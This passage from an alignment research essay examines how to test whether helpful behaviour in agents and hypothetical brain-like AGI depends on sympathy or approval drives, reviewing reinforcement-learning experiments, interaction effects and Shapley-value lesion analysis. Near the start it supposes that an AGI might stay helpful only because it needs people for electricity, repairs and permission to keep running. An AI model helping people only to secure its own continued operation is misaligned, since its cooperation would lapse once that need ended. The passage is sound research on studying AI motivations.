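A different selfish reward could have reversed the result. Suppose the Possessor got one point for every step it spent at High. At the discount rate that Yoshida and Man used, where each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, a long future at High adds up to about 100 points ($1/(1-0.99)$). Passing food once would lose the Possessor about a tenth of a point on average, because of the 10 percent risk of one step at Low. A Possessor with no sympathy should then pass food every few steps to keep the episode from ending. It would look generous, and removing sympathy from its coupled counterpart would make little difference.

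Coupling was necessary for sharing in this experiment partly because Yoshida and Man's design gave the selfish agents nothing to gain from the Partner's survival. A brain-like AGI would usually benefit from people's survival, because it would need them for electricity, repairs and permission to keep running. That need alone might keep it just as helpful after an engineer switched off its sympathy.

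### Carrying food and reading expressions

In a second world, the agents are less likely to share by accident. The Possessor moves along a row of five squares, with the food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. To feed the Partner, the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over without eating it on the way. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, so the Partner needs a delivery about every 33 steps. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so the Possessor can also kill the Partner by overfeeding it.

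The agents without coupling again failed to learn to share, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy. The coupled agents did learn, but those that couldn't see the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its deficit varied a lot.

In the third world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can help the other. An agent can't move if its energy drops below −0.7, and accidents occasionally put one of them in that state. Its energy then takes 300 steps to fall to −1, which ends the episode, so its partner has time to fetch food. Yoshida and Man show one coupled agent fetching food for another in this way. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, although a rescued partner could have helped its rescuer later. One neural network controlled both agents, so a habit of rescuing would have protected each of them. Their failure to learn it is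 therefore a little more informative than in the other worlds, where the Partner could do nothing in return.

All three worlds give the Possessor direct access to the Partner's energy, either as an observation or through the reward. People have to work out how others feel from their faces and voices, so Yoshida and Man added a version of this to the first two worlds. Each agent's energy produces an "expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent can see, through a rule that is random but the same for both agents. The Possessor knows its own energy and can see its own expression, so it learns to infer energy from expressions by practising on itself. It then applies the same method to the Partner, much as people do in Byrnes's theory.

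Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained in some agents to find out whether it mattered. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the five-square world over 20 runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Not coupled, sees the raw expression** | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| **Not coupled, sees the decoded energy** | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
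| **Coupled, sees neither** | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| **Coupled, sees the raw expression** | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| **Coupled, sees the decoded energy** | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps ($1/0.003$). The uncoupled agents' scores are all close to this, so they seem to have done almost nothing for their Partners. Coupled agents with a trained decoder lasted at least six times as long.

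With an untrained decoder, survival fell, clearly so in the agents that could see the Partner, but it surprisingly stayed far above the level of the uncoupled agents. The untrained decoder should have made the coupling useless, because the Possessor's reward then depended on an arbitrary function of the Partner's expression. Yoshida and Man suspect that the result has to do with energy being continuous, since they didn't see it in the first world, and they call for more experiments. Perhaps an arbitrary function of the Partner's energy still goes down in some runs when the Partner eats, so some Possessors happened to be rewarded for feeding it. The very wide intervals would fit a mixture of runs that worked and runs that failed.

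Whatever the explanation, scrambling a component is different from removing it. An untrained decoder distorts the connection with the other agent's state, whereas shuffling the sympathy signal breaks it. An engineer who used an untrained decoder as her ablation would underestimate how much the agent's helpfulness depended on sympathy.

The same two researchers had published an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). It used the same four conditions and three worlds, without the decoder, and reached the same conclusion. The two papers are better treated as one line of evidence than as an experiment and its replication.

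### A reward for reputation

Approval is harder to build into a small agent than sympathy, because someone else has to give it. McKee, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) avoided this problem in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* by comparing the agents' contributions to a common task. They used a video game called Clean Up, in which five players collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing once the pollution passes a certain level. Any player can go and clean the river, but gets no apples while doing so.

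This is a social dilemma because everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player does better if somebody else cleans it. The researchers checked that this was also true for people. Among human players, each extra unit of cleaning above the group's average was associated with about one apple fewer for the person who did it. When the group's average rose by one unit, its members' average harvest rose by about 3.7 apples.

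McKee and colleagues gave each artificial player a point for every apple, plus a second reward:

$$r_i = -\alpha\,\max(\bar c - c,\,0) \;-\; \beta\,\max(c - \bar c,\,0)$$

Here $c$ is a running score of how much the player has cleaned recently, and $\bar c$ is the player's estimate of the group's average. The first term penalizes a player for cleaning less than average and the second for cleaning more. The values of $\alpha$ were drawn from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and those of $\beta$ from 0.16 to 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind is about fifteen times as large as the penalty for getting ahead. A player loses about 5.4 points of reward per step when its score is 2 points below the average, and about 0.36 when it is 2 points above.

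They call this an intrinsic motivation for reputation. It differs from Approval Reward in that no player has an opinion about any other. The program just compares cleaning scores. If no one cleans, no one is penalized, because everyone is exactly average, and the first player to start cleaning would lose a little reward. The reward is closer to a wish to keep up with the others than to a wish to be liked, so whether it makes an agent helpful depends on what the others are doing.

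The researchers then compared two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player knows how much each of the others has cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the agents register only the cleaning within nine squares of them, on a map 23 squares wide. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, divided them into 24 groups of five and had each group play seven rounds. They also had 24 groups of five people play seven rounds in each condition. In the identifiable rounds, the people had distinct colours and could see bars showing everyone's cleaning. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own bar.

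| | Identifiable | Anonymous | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents: steps spent cleaning, per group** | 422 | 299 | −29% |
| **Agents: points, per group** | 604 | 339 | −44% |
| **People: steps spent cleaning, per group** | 396 | 337 | −15% |
| **People: points, per group** | 1227 | 982 | −20% |

(The agents' points aren't comparable with the people's, because the human rounds were twice as long and the researchers used different settings for how fast apples grew.)

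Both agents and people cleaned less and earned less when they were anonymous. When they were identifiable, both took turns at the river more and kept to separate stretches of it less. In a questionnaire, the people reported worrying more about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable rounds (an average of 4.03 on a seven-point scale) than in the anonymous rounds (1.82).

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same experiment again with identical numbers, so the two papers are not independent results. Kevin McKee is no longer among the authors, and the interpretation has changed in places. The new version describes the agents' anonymous condition as noise in the information about contributions, while the old one describes it as a limited range of vision.

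The later version also overstates the effect. Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation in this game, for people as well as agents, but the anonymous human groups still did 85 percent as much cleaning as the identifiable ones. The experiment doesn't show why people kept cleaning without a visible reputation. They may have been motivated by concern for the group, self-interest (a player can gain from a cleaner river even after doing the work), or approval they only imagined.

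The larger problem for studying drive ablation is that the experiment never switched the reputation reward off. The agents had it in both conditions, with the same weights, and anonymity only made the information it used less accurate. An agent eating apples may have missed the cleaners at the far end of the map, underestimated the average, and so received no penalty for staying in the orchard. No group had $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to zero, so we can't tell how much of the 299 steps of anonymous cleaning came from a reward that was still partly working.

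Judging from other studies, agents without the reputation reward would probably have done very little cleaning. Hughes and colleagues note that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all, and that self-interested agents generally fail in social dilemmas unless someone modifies them. But those studies used other training runs, and a proper ablation would compare agents that differ only in the reward.

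### Other rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers had produced cooperation in Clean Up in two other ways before they tried reputation. In 2018, Edward Hughes and a different set of co-authors used *inequity aversion*, which penalises an agent when its own rewards rise too far above the group's average. An agent that eats while others clean soon gets ahead of them, and the penalty gives it a reason to stop and help the others catch up. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and her co-authors used a reward for *social influence*, which an agent receives when its actions have a large effect on what other agents do next.

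Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect either of these rewards, because neither depends on knowing who is who. That would be a useful test if someone ran it. At the moment, an observer who sees an agent leave the orchard to clean the river can't tell whether it dislikes being richer than the others, dislikes falling behind their efforts, or enjoys having an effect on them. Enjoying influence isn't obviously kind, since an agent rewarded for it might just as readily block the others' path to the apples if that changed their behaviour more.

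### Turning empathy up and down

A more recent model varies the weight on another agent's welfare in small steps. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts what its partner will do and then favours the action with the higher value of

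$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own expected payoff} \;+\; \lambda\times\text{partner's expected payoff}$$

Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that minimise expected free energy. In this model, expected free energy is mostly the negative of the expected payoff, though some versions also include a bonus for learning about the partner. The agent is selfish when $\lambda = 0$ and cares only about its partner when $\lambda = 1$.

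With these payoffs, cooperating beats defecting by $5\lambda - p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperation becomes worthwhile at $\lambda = 0.2$ if the partner is sure to defect, but only at $\lambda = 0.4$ if the partner is sure to cooperate, because betraying a cooperator gains more. When both agents had the same $\lambda$, they both cooperated in half of the rounds at about 0.40 and in more than 80 percent by 0.50. A small reduction in empathy can therefore have no effect or eliminate most cooperation, depending on the starting value of $\lambda$.

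Yoshida and Man gave the Partner's deficit half the weight of the Possessor's own, which on the same scale is $\lambda = 0.5/1.5$, or about 0.33. That was plenty for sharing food but would fall short of the halfway point for a matched pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An engineer who tested her agent on only one task couldn't tell whether a weight that looked strong there would look negligible in another.

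Albarracin and colleagues also tested whether understanding a partner could replace caring about it. Some of their agents learned the partner's tendencies, including how much empathy it seemed to have, but at $\lambda = 0$ this didn't materially change how often they cooperated. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agents had failed in the same way, in a very different kind of model. In both cases, though, knowledge didn't help partly because the agents had little to gain from cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues found that planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that reciprocated, so a selfish agent that plans far enough ahead might cooperate with such a partner for its own benefit.

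Removing empathy from one agent in a pair had a different effect from removing it from both. When one agent had $\lambda = 0.6$ and the other had $\lambda = 0$, the empathetic agent kept cooperating while the selfish one kept defecting and scored 5 points more in every round. An ablation can therefore raise an agent's own score while lowering its partner's. If the engineer evaluated her robot only by how well it did its own job, removing its sympathy might look like an improvement.

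### When the reward was missing

Yoshida and Man chose the coupling before training and never changed it. They found that agents needed coupling to *acquire* the habit of sharing in these worlds, with this selfish reward and this much practice. They did not test what would happen if an agent that already shared food lost its coupling. Once trained, these agents no longer use the reward, so the test would only work if they went on learning without the coupling. The habit would probably fade, because each pass carries a small risk to the Possessor, but that depends on whether the learned habit can persist without the coupling.

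In Clean Up, the agents also spent their whole training in one condition, and the researchers tested them in that same condition with learning turned off. The researchers never moved agents trained as identifiable into an anonymous game. The human players, however, played both kinds of round in one session, and they came to the anonymous rounds with years of practice at caring about their reputations. The similarity between the agents' 29 percent drop and the people's 15 percent drop is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the first measures what the agents failed to learn under anonymity and the second measures how people adjusted to it.

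Hughes and colleagues think the reputation reward mainly helped the group learn a way of playing in which the river stays clean and everyone eats more. By the end of training, it was small compared with the reward from apples, and it was never positive. If they are right, the missing test, switching the reward off after training, might change little at first, even though the agents might never have learned to clean without it. But each agent would still gain by leaving the cleaning to others, so the cleaning could also break down as soon as the agents resumed learning.

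Albarracin and colleagues' agents don't learn their values from reward. They use $\lambda$ in every choice, so changing it changes their behaviour immediately, much as removing sympathy might immediately alter how a brain-like agent evaluates a plan. But they have no learned desires that could keep the cooperation going. Because the formula nearly guarantees that cooperation will disappear as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the simulation is more useful for showing where the change happens than for confirming that it does.

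None of these agents had a sympathy-like reward and an approval-like reward at the same time, so none of them matches the invented robot that helped for either reason.

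## How can drives be told apart when they interact?

Removing drives one at a time gives a reliable answer only if each drive contributes the same amount whatever the others are doing. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), Tong, Lu and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail. They trained agents with a task reward alone, with an added reward for improving another person's situation, with an added penalty for damaging the surroundings, and with both additions. The penalty isn't Approval Reward, so this doesn't reproduce the example of the robot on the steps, but it has the same four versions of the agent. In one test, the version with only the task reward saved people almost as often as the version with both additions.

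### Breaking a vat to save someone

The task comes from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent moves on a small grid and must reach a goal square. It gets 1 point for arriving and loses 0.01 at every step. It can move, stay put or smash, which destroys every vat on the squares directly beside it. If it walks into a vat, it stays there until the episode ends. In some worlds a person is already trapped in a vat, and only smashing the vat frees them. The task reward includes no term for people or vats.

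The other two terms both depend on how much the agent thinks it could achieve from a given position. The program makes up 30 random reward functions, and the agent learns from its own experience how much of each one it could collect. $Q_i(s,a)$ is its estimate for random reward $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The side-effect penalty adds up what an action would put out of reach:

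$$R_{\text{side}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

Nobody can mend a broken vat, so smashing one rules out some of the random goals, and gains on other goals don't offset the loss. The empathy term makes the same comparison from the other person's position, and counts gains as well as losses:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\big)$$

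Someone in a vat can't go anywhere, so freeing them raises the value of their position. The agent can work this out because it has blundered into vats itself. This term is closer to a reward for giving people options than to a reward for making them happy, but it does the job of sympathy here. The full reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = \frac{R_{\text{task}}-\alpha R_{\text{side}}+\beta R_{\text{emp}}}{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$$

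where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Tong and colleagues don't explain what they did with the denominator when they removed a term. If the weights are equal and $\alpha$ drops to zero, the denominator halves and everything that remains doubles. That wouldn't change which plan is best, but it could change how well the agent learns.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over the last 100. About 1 percent of the agent's actions were still random at that point, so a rate of 0.998 effectively means always and 0.003 effectively means never. Each cell gives the share of trapped people the agent rescued, then the share of vats it left intact.

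| World | Task only | Task and penalty | Task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty vat on the route** | – / 0.038 | – / 0.995 | – / 0.007 | – / 0.992 |
| **Person's vat on the route** | 0.987 / 0.013 | 0.003 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.998 / 0.002 |
| **Person's vat off to the side** | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.002 | 0.998 / 0.002 |
| **C-shaped, vats empty** | – / 0.499 | – / 0.666 | – / 0.497 | – / 0.666 |
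| **C-shaped, person in a vat** | 0.003 / 0.502 | 0.002 / 0.733 | 0.998 / 0.498 | 0.995 / 0.502 |
| **Rescue needs a detour, with a spare vat nearby** | 0.035 / 0.973 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.561 | 0.997 / 0.519 |

When the person's vat was on the route, the full agent almost always rescued them, the agent without empathy almost never did, and the agent with neither term did 98.7 percent of the time. An engineer who had trained only the first two agents would wrongly conclude that rescue requires empathy.

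Tong and colleagues point out that the plain agent was taking a shortcut. Smashing the vat adds one step, while any detour on a grid adds at least two, so the agent may have saved the person's life to gain 0.01 points. It smashed the vat just as readily when nobody was inside. The side-effect penalty stopped the agent from taking the shortcut, which left the person in the vat, and empathy then made the rescue worth the damage. Empathy was therefore necessary for rescue only in an agent that avoids breaking things.

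Whether any drive is necessary for a behavior depends on which other drives the agent has, so an engineer who reports that her robot needs sympathy in order to help should also report the robot's other drives.

The results also depend heavily on where the vat is. When it was off to the side, the plain agent had no selfish reason to break it. The rescue rate there was 0.000 without empathy and 0.998 with it, whether or not the agent had the penalty. In the C-shaped world with a trapped person, the plain agent broke about half of the vats but hardly ever freed anyone, presumably because an empty vat was in its way.

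Tong and colleagues also tested Empathy DQN, an older method in which an agent evaluates another's situation by estimating how well it would do at its own task in that situation. The agent seemed to do well when the trapped person was close to its route, but it did poorly when a rescue required a detour. Someone who had tested it only with the person close to its route might have called it compassionate.

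The engineer testing the robot on the steps should therefore make sure that the woman's keys don't open any door the robot needs. The engineer should also make the robot give something up to help, and vary how much. If the robot will go ten metres out of its way for a stranger but not a hundred, the engineer has learned roughly how much the stranger's keys matter to it. She can't learn this from a test in which the robot gives up nothing by helping.

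### Measuring the interaction

Two drives interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. With two drives, four measurements are enough to calculate the interaction. Let $E$ be 1 if the agent has empathy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P$ do the same for the penalty. Any four rescue rates fit the formula

$$v = v_0 + a\,E + b\,P + c\,E P$$

The interaction effect is $c$, the rate with both terms, minus the rates with each term alone, plus the rate with neither. With the person's vat on the route, $v_0 = 0.987$, $a = 0.013$, $b = -0.984$ and

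$$c = 0.998 - 1.000 - 0.003 + 0.987 = 0.982$$

Empathy adds almost nothing to the plain agent, but it adds 0.995 to an agent that has the penalty. When the vat is off to the side, $c$ is zero, and removing one term at a time gives the right answer.

A positive interaction means that a drive adds more to the behaviour when the other drive is present. In the invented results for the robot in the corridor, the interaction with a colleague watching was negative, at $91 - 86 - 74 + 12 = -57$ points, because either drive could produce most of the behaviour on its own.

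Removing one drive at a time gives the wrong total in both cases. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a paper on tracing the routes information takes through a neural network, explains the error with a small formula like the one above. You count the interaction twice if you remove each part from the whole and add up the losses, and you don't count it at all if you start with nothing and try each part alone.

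Summing the effects of single terms can give a large error, as it does for the vat agents. Removing empathy from the full agent lowers the rescue rate by 0.995, and removing the penalty raises it by 0.002, which would suggest that the two terms together contribute 0.993. Adding each term alone to the plain agent changes the rate by 0.013 for empathy and −0.984 for the penalty, a total of −0.971. The full agent's rescue rate is actually 0.011 higher than the plain agent's.

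### Sharing out the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, for the problem of dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each is credited with whatever the total gains when they arrive. The credit depends on the order, so Shapley took the average over every possible order. For a drive $i$ out of $n$ drives,

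$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ runs through all the orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of drives that come before $i$, and $v$ is the behaviour the engineer is measuring. This average is the drive's Shapley value.

Two drives can be added in only two orders. With the person's vat on the route, empathy contributes 0.013 if it is added first and 0.995 if it is added after the penalty. The penalty contributes −0.984 if it is added first and −0.002 if it is added after empathy.

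$$\phi_{\text{emp}} = \tfrac12(0.013+0.995) = 0.504 \qquad \phi_{\text{side}} = \tfrac12(-0.984-0.002) = -0.493$$

The two drives' Shapley values sum to 0.011, which is exactly the difference between the full agent and the plain one. With two drives, each Shapley value includes half of the interaction. The same calculation gives very different numbers for the other rescue worlds.

| World | Empathy | Side-effect penalty | Interaction |
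|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's vat on the route** | 0.504 | −0.493 | 0.982 |
| **Person's vat off to the side** | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **C-shaped, person in a vat** | 0.994 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| **Rescue needs a detour** | 0.981 | −0.019 | 0.032 |

Shapley values add up to the drives' total effect, give equal credit to interchangeable drives, and give zero to a drive that never makes a difference. But they are averages, and no two of the vat agents differed by 0.504, which is empathy's Shapley value. Empathy made almost no difference in one pair and nearly all the difference in the other, yet a drive that added 0.504 in both pairs would have the same Shapley value.

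The penalty's value of −0.493 is even easier to misread. Removing the penalty from the finished agent would raise the rescue rate only from 0.998 to 1.000, so the value doesn't mean that the penalty prevents half of all rescues. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of changing the agent she has should use the difference between those two rates rather than the average.

The Shapley values also leave out the most important fact about this world, that the plain agent was already rescuing people for selfish reasons. They divide up only the 0.011 that the two terms added to its rate of 0.987. By that measure, empathy and the penalty together did almost nothing, although they changed the agent's reason for breaking vats from saving a step to saving a person. I would want to see all four rates before any summary of them.

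Averages over training runs can hide a similar split. Tong and colleagues say the full agent walks round without smashing anything in the C-shaped world with empty vats, but on average it left only 0.666 of the vats whole, compared with 0.499 for the plain agent. If that world contains two vats, the full agent's average would be consistent with a third of the runs sparing both vats and the rest breaking one.

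The engineer also has to decide which drives to include in the calculation. Suppose a robot without curiosity never learns anything and so never helps, a curious robot without sympathy helps 10 percent of the time, and a robot with both helps 90 percent of the time. Sympathy's Shapley value is then 40 points, because in half of the orders sympathy is added before curiosity and has no effect. If the engineer keeps curiosity switched on in every version, sympathy's value is 80 points. This is a better answer to her question, because she was never going to build a robot without curiosity.

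### A network that needed a second lesion

Neuroscientists faced this problem before anyone raised it for drives. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) doubted that single lesions were adequate even for simple neural systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The method damages many combinations of parts and uses the results to calculate each part's Shapley value. They tested it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and on experiments in which researchers had temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

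Experiments on cats show why it matters to test regions in combination. Cooling certain regions on one side of the brain makes a cat ignore things on the opposite side of its visual field, and also cooling a region on the other side can reverse the deficit. Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016) analysed such data in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain* and found that regions on the left had negative Shapley values for noticing things on the left.

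*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) found the same kind of reversal in a network small enough to explain completely. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and it played the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1652 for a typical human.

The first lesions each disabled one part of the network. The most damaging one removed a connection from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet disabling neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, left the network playing about as well as before.

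Neuron 0 was the output for doing nothing. Another neuron kept exciting it, but its connection to itself suppressed it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 dominated and the player stood still while the aliens shot at it. Removing the exciting input as well solved the problem, because there was no longer any excitation to suppress. That input had looked harmless when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed it alone, but its Shapley value was strongly negative. They warn that a Shapley value doesn't reveal a mechanism, and they had to examine the neurons' activity to find this one.

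A robot's drives could be arranged in the same way. Suppose an engineer includes Provocation Reward, so the robot enjoys upsetting people it sees as enemies, but sympathy for bystanders keeps it from starting fights. The robot would start fights if the engineer removed only sympathy, but would be polite if the engineer removed both drives. Removing sympathy alone would suggest that the robot's politeness comes from sympathy, when sympathy was only cancelling out a drive the robot would be better off without.

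### The number of robots

Testing every combination of $n$ drives requires $2^n$ versions of the robot. Two drives require four versions and ten require 1,024, or 40,960 robots if the engineer trains forty of each version. Byrnes thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives, and even twenty would require more than a million versions.

She could remove drives only singly and in pairs. For twenty drives that takes 211 versions, including the intact robot, but it can miss an effect that appears only when three drives are gone. Alternatively, she could add the drives one at a time in many random orders and average how much each one changes the helping rate. A hundred random orders of twenty drives need at most 1,902 versions. If a drive's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its average is 3 points, not counting differences between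 identically built robots. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders for their network.

Researchers can also predict the results of combinations they haven't tested. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a study of how the worm *C. elegans* finds its way towards chemicals. The original researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser. Eight pairs allow 256 combinations. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 and used a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65 to 80 percent of the variation in results they had held back, depending on the chemical. One pair of neurons contributed negatively, which agreed with later evidence that those neurons help the worm avoid poisons. But a model of this kind can easily miss an interaction that appears in none of the combinations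 used to fit it.

The method can be applied to large networks. Dixit and colleagues (2025) used it on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*. But they damaged a finished network, so testing each new combination only required running it again. An engineer who removes drives before training has to train a new agent for each combination, so she will probably have to choose a handful of drives in advance and leave the others on.

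### Looking away

Sympathy and approval are a good choice for that handful because Byrnes's theory predicts a strong interaction between them. In *Social drives 1*, he says that sympathy also tempts people to look away from suffering, or to convince themselves that the sufferer is fine, and that approval helps to keep them looking. He thinks approval also explains why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem. The relief from sympathy alone feels more like having a burden lifted.

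Suppose an engineer removes Approval Reward from the robot on the steps. The robot may dislike the woman's distress as much as before, but it has lost a reason to keep her in mind, so it looks away and walks on, even though it had been helping her out of sympathy.

To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose the robot keeps paying attention to the woman 90 percent of the time with Approval Reward and 30 percent of the time without it. If it pays attention and has Sympathy Reward, it helps 90 percent of the time, but it never helps without Sympathy Reward. For simplicity, suppose also that Approval Reward has no other effect.

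| | Free to look away | Can't look away |
|---|---|---|
| **Both drives** | 81% | 90% |
| **Sympathy only** | 27% | 90% |
| **Approval only** | 0% | 0% |
| **Neither** | 0% | 0% |

When the robot is free to look away, removing the approval drive cuts its helping from 81 to 27 percent. Approval contributes by keeping the robot's attention on the woman, and none of the help is a bid for admiration, though the engineer might conclude from the drop that two-thirds of it was. The Shapley values, 54 points for sympathy and 27 for approval, don't correct this mistake, because they measure how much each drive contributes to the helping, not whether it contributes as a motive or by directing attention.

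The second column can distinguish the drives. If the engineer arranges the scene so that the robot has to keep attending to the woman, removing approval makes no difference. This reuses Batson's locked door for a different purpose. It would be hard to do properly with people and brain-like agents, because a robot that can't turn its head can still decide that the woman is only pretending. The engineer would need to check how unhappy the robot thinks she is and how much it thinks she matters, as well as where its camera is pointing.

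She can also measure attention directly. If Byrnes is right, removing either drive should reduce helping, but only removing approval should make the robot look away sooner. A robot without sympathy has nothing unpleasant to escape from, so it should look for at least as long as the intact robot, and do nothing. If approval were just a second motive for helping, there would be no particular reason to expect a robot without it to look away sooner.

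Another test is to restore the robot's attention to people without restoring the approval. Byrnes suspects that people have a separate drive to think about and interact with others. The engineer could give the robot a small reward for doing this, regardless of what anyone thinks of the robot. If it starts helping again, approval had probably been keeping its attention on people.

Byrnes doesn't think approval is the only drive that can hold attention. Anxiety can make it hard to stop thinking about something unpleasant, and love may have a similar effect. Suppose that either approval or anxiety is enough to hold the robot's attention, and that the robot then helps if it has sympathy. Removing either approval or anxiety alone changes nothing, but removing both ends the helping. *Lost in translation*, an article on causation in the brain, uses the term *INUS condition* for a cause like approval.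 It is an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a set of causes that is **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. Approval can't produce help by itself, and sympathy can't either, but the two together can. That combination is unnecessary because anxiety and sympathy would have produced the same help.

The interaction between two drives can also change sign with the situation. Approval supports sympathy when the robot would rather look away from the woman on the steps, but opposes it when sympathy tempts the robot to secretly give an unhappy friend an antidepressant. An engineer who scored both situations as "acting to relieve distress" and averaged the results could find almost no interaction, even though the drives interact strongly in each one.

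## Does learned kindness outlast the drive that taught it?

If an engineer switches off a trained robot's sympathy, its helpfulness could vanish at once, fade over weeks or continue indefinitely. All three are possible even if sympathy was the only reason the robot ever helped anyone. The result depends on whether the robot has stored a value for helping, and whether it is still learning.

### Twelve more favours

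Suppose a robot has learned to value helping someone at $V = 1$. Helping costs it 0.3 in lost time, so it helps whenever $V$ is above 0.3. The engineer then removes its sympathy, and nothing else rewards helping. Each time the robot helps, it gets zero reward and moves $V$ a tenth of the way towards zero:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(0 - V)$$

After $n$ favours, $V = 0.9^n$. After eleven favours, $V$ is 0.31, so the robot helps a twelfth time. That lowers $V$ to 0.28, and the robot stops helping.

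If the engineer freezes the robot's learning before she removes sympathy, $V$ stays at 1 and the robot never stops helping. Another kind of robot might store no value for helping, and instead predict what would happen if it helped and run the reward function on the predicted result. With sympathy gone, that result is worth 0 and helping still carries a penalty of 0.3, so this robot never helps again. The table shows how many times each robot helps in thirty scenes after the removal.

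| | Scenes 1–10 | Scenes 11–20 | Scenes 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored value, still learning** | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Stored value, learning frozen** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Runs the reward function each time** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tested the learning robot in only ten scenes would see a perfect score and wrongly conclude that its helping had nothing to do with sympathy, which was the only thing that had ever made helping worthwhile.

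The number of scenes an experimenter needs depends on details she may not know in advance. If the robot learned a tenth as fast, it would do 120 favours before it stopped. With a penalty of 0.6 per favour it would stop after five, and with a penalty of 0.1 it would stop after 22, so favours with higher penalties disappear sooner. The decline depends on the number of favours, not on elapsed time, so a robot that meets one person in need per week would take twelve weeks to stop.

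### Can a desire survive without reward?

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be like the robot that gradually stops. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that reward keeps updating desires throughout life, so a desire that no longer predicts reward soon goes away. If you do something you usually like and find it completely miserable and embarrassing, you might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. He accepts that some learning in brains happens in one period and then stops, as in filial imprinting, where a young bird learns whom to follow, but he doesn't think desires work that way.

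Knowledge can outlast a desire. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. If someone tells him that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, he knows more but wants the same things. Similarly, a robot that had lost its desire to help could still know how to find a woman's keys and that finding them would cheer her up.

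In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued instead that something people first do as a means to an end can become a motive in its own right. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living, but still longs for it when he no longer needs the money.

It is hard to tell from such a case whether the old motive survives without any reward or is sustained by a new one. Perhaps the sailor enjoys his memories, or likes being the sort of man who belongs at sea. The same problem arises if the robot, after losing sympathy, still gets a reward of 0.5 from approval for each favour. $V$ then falls towards 0.5 instead of zero, so it never reaches 0.3 and the robot keeps helping. An observer might call that functional autonomy, but the helping would now depend on approval.

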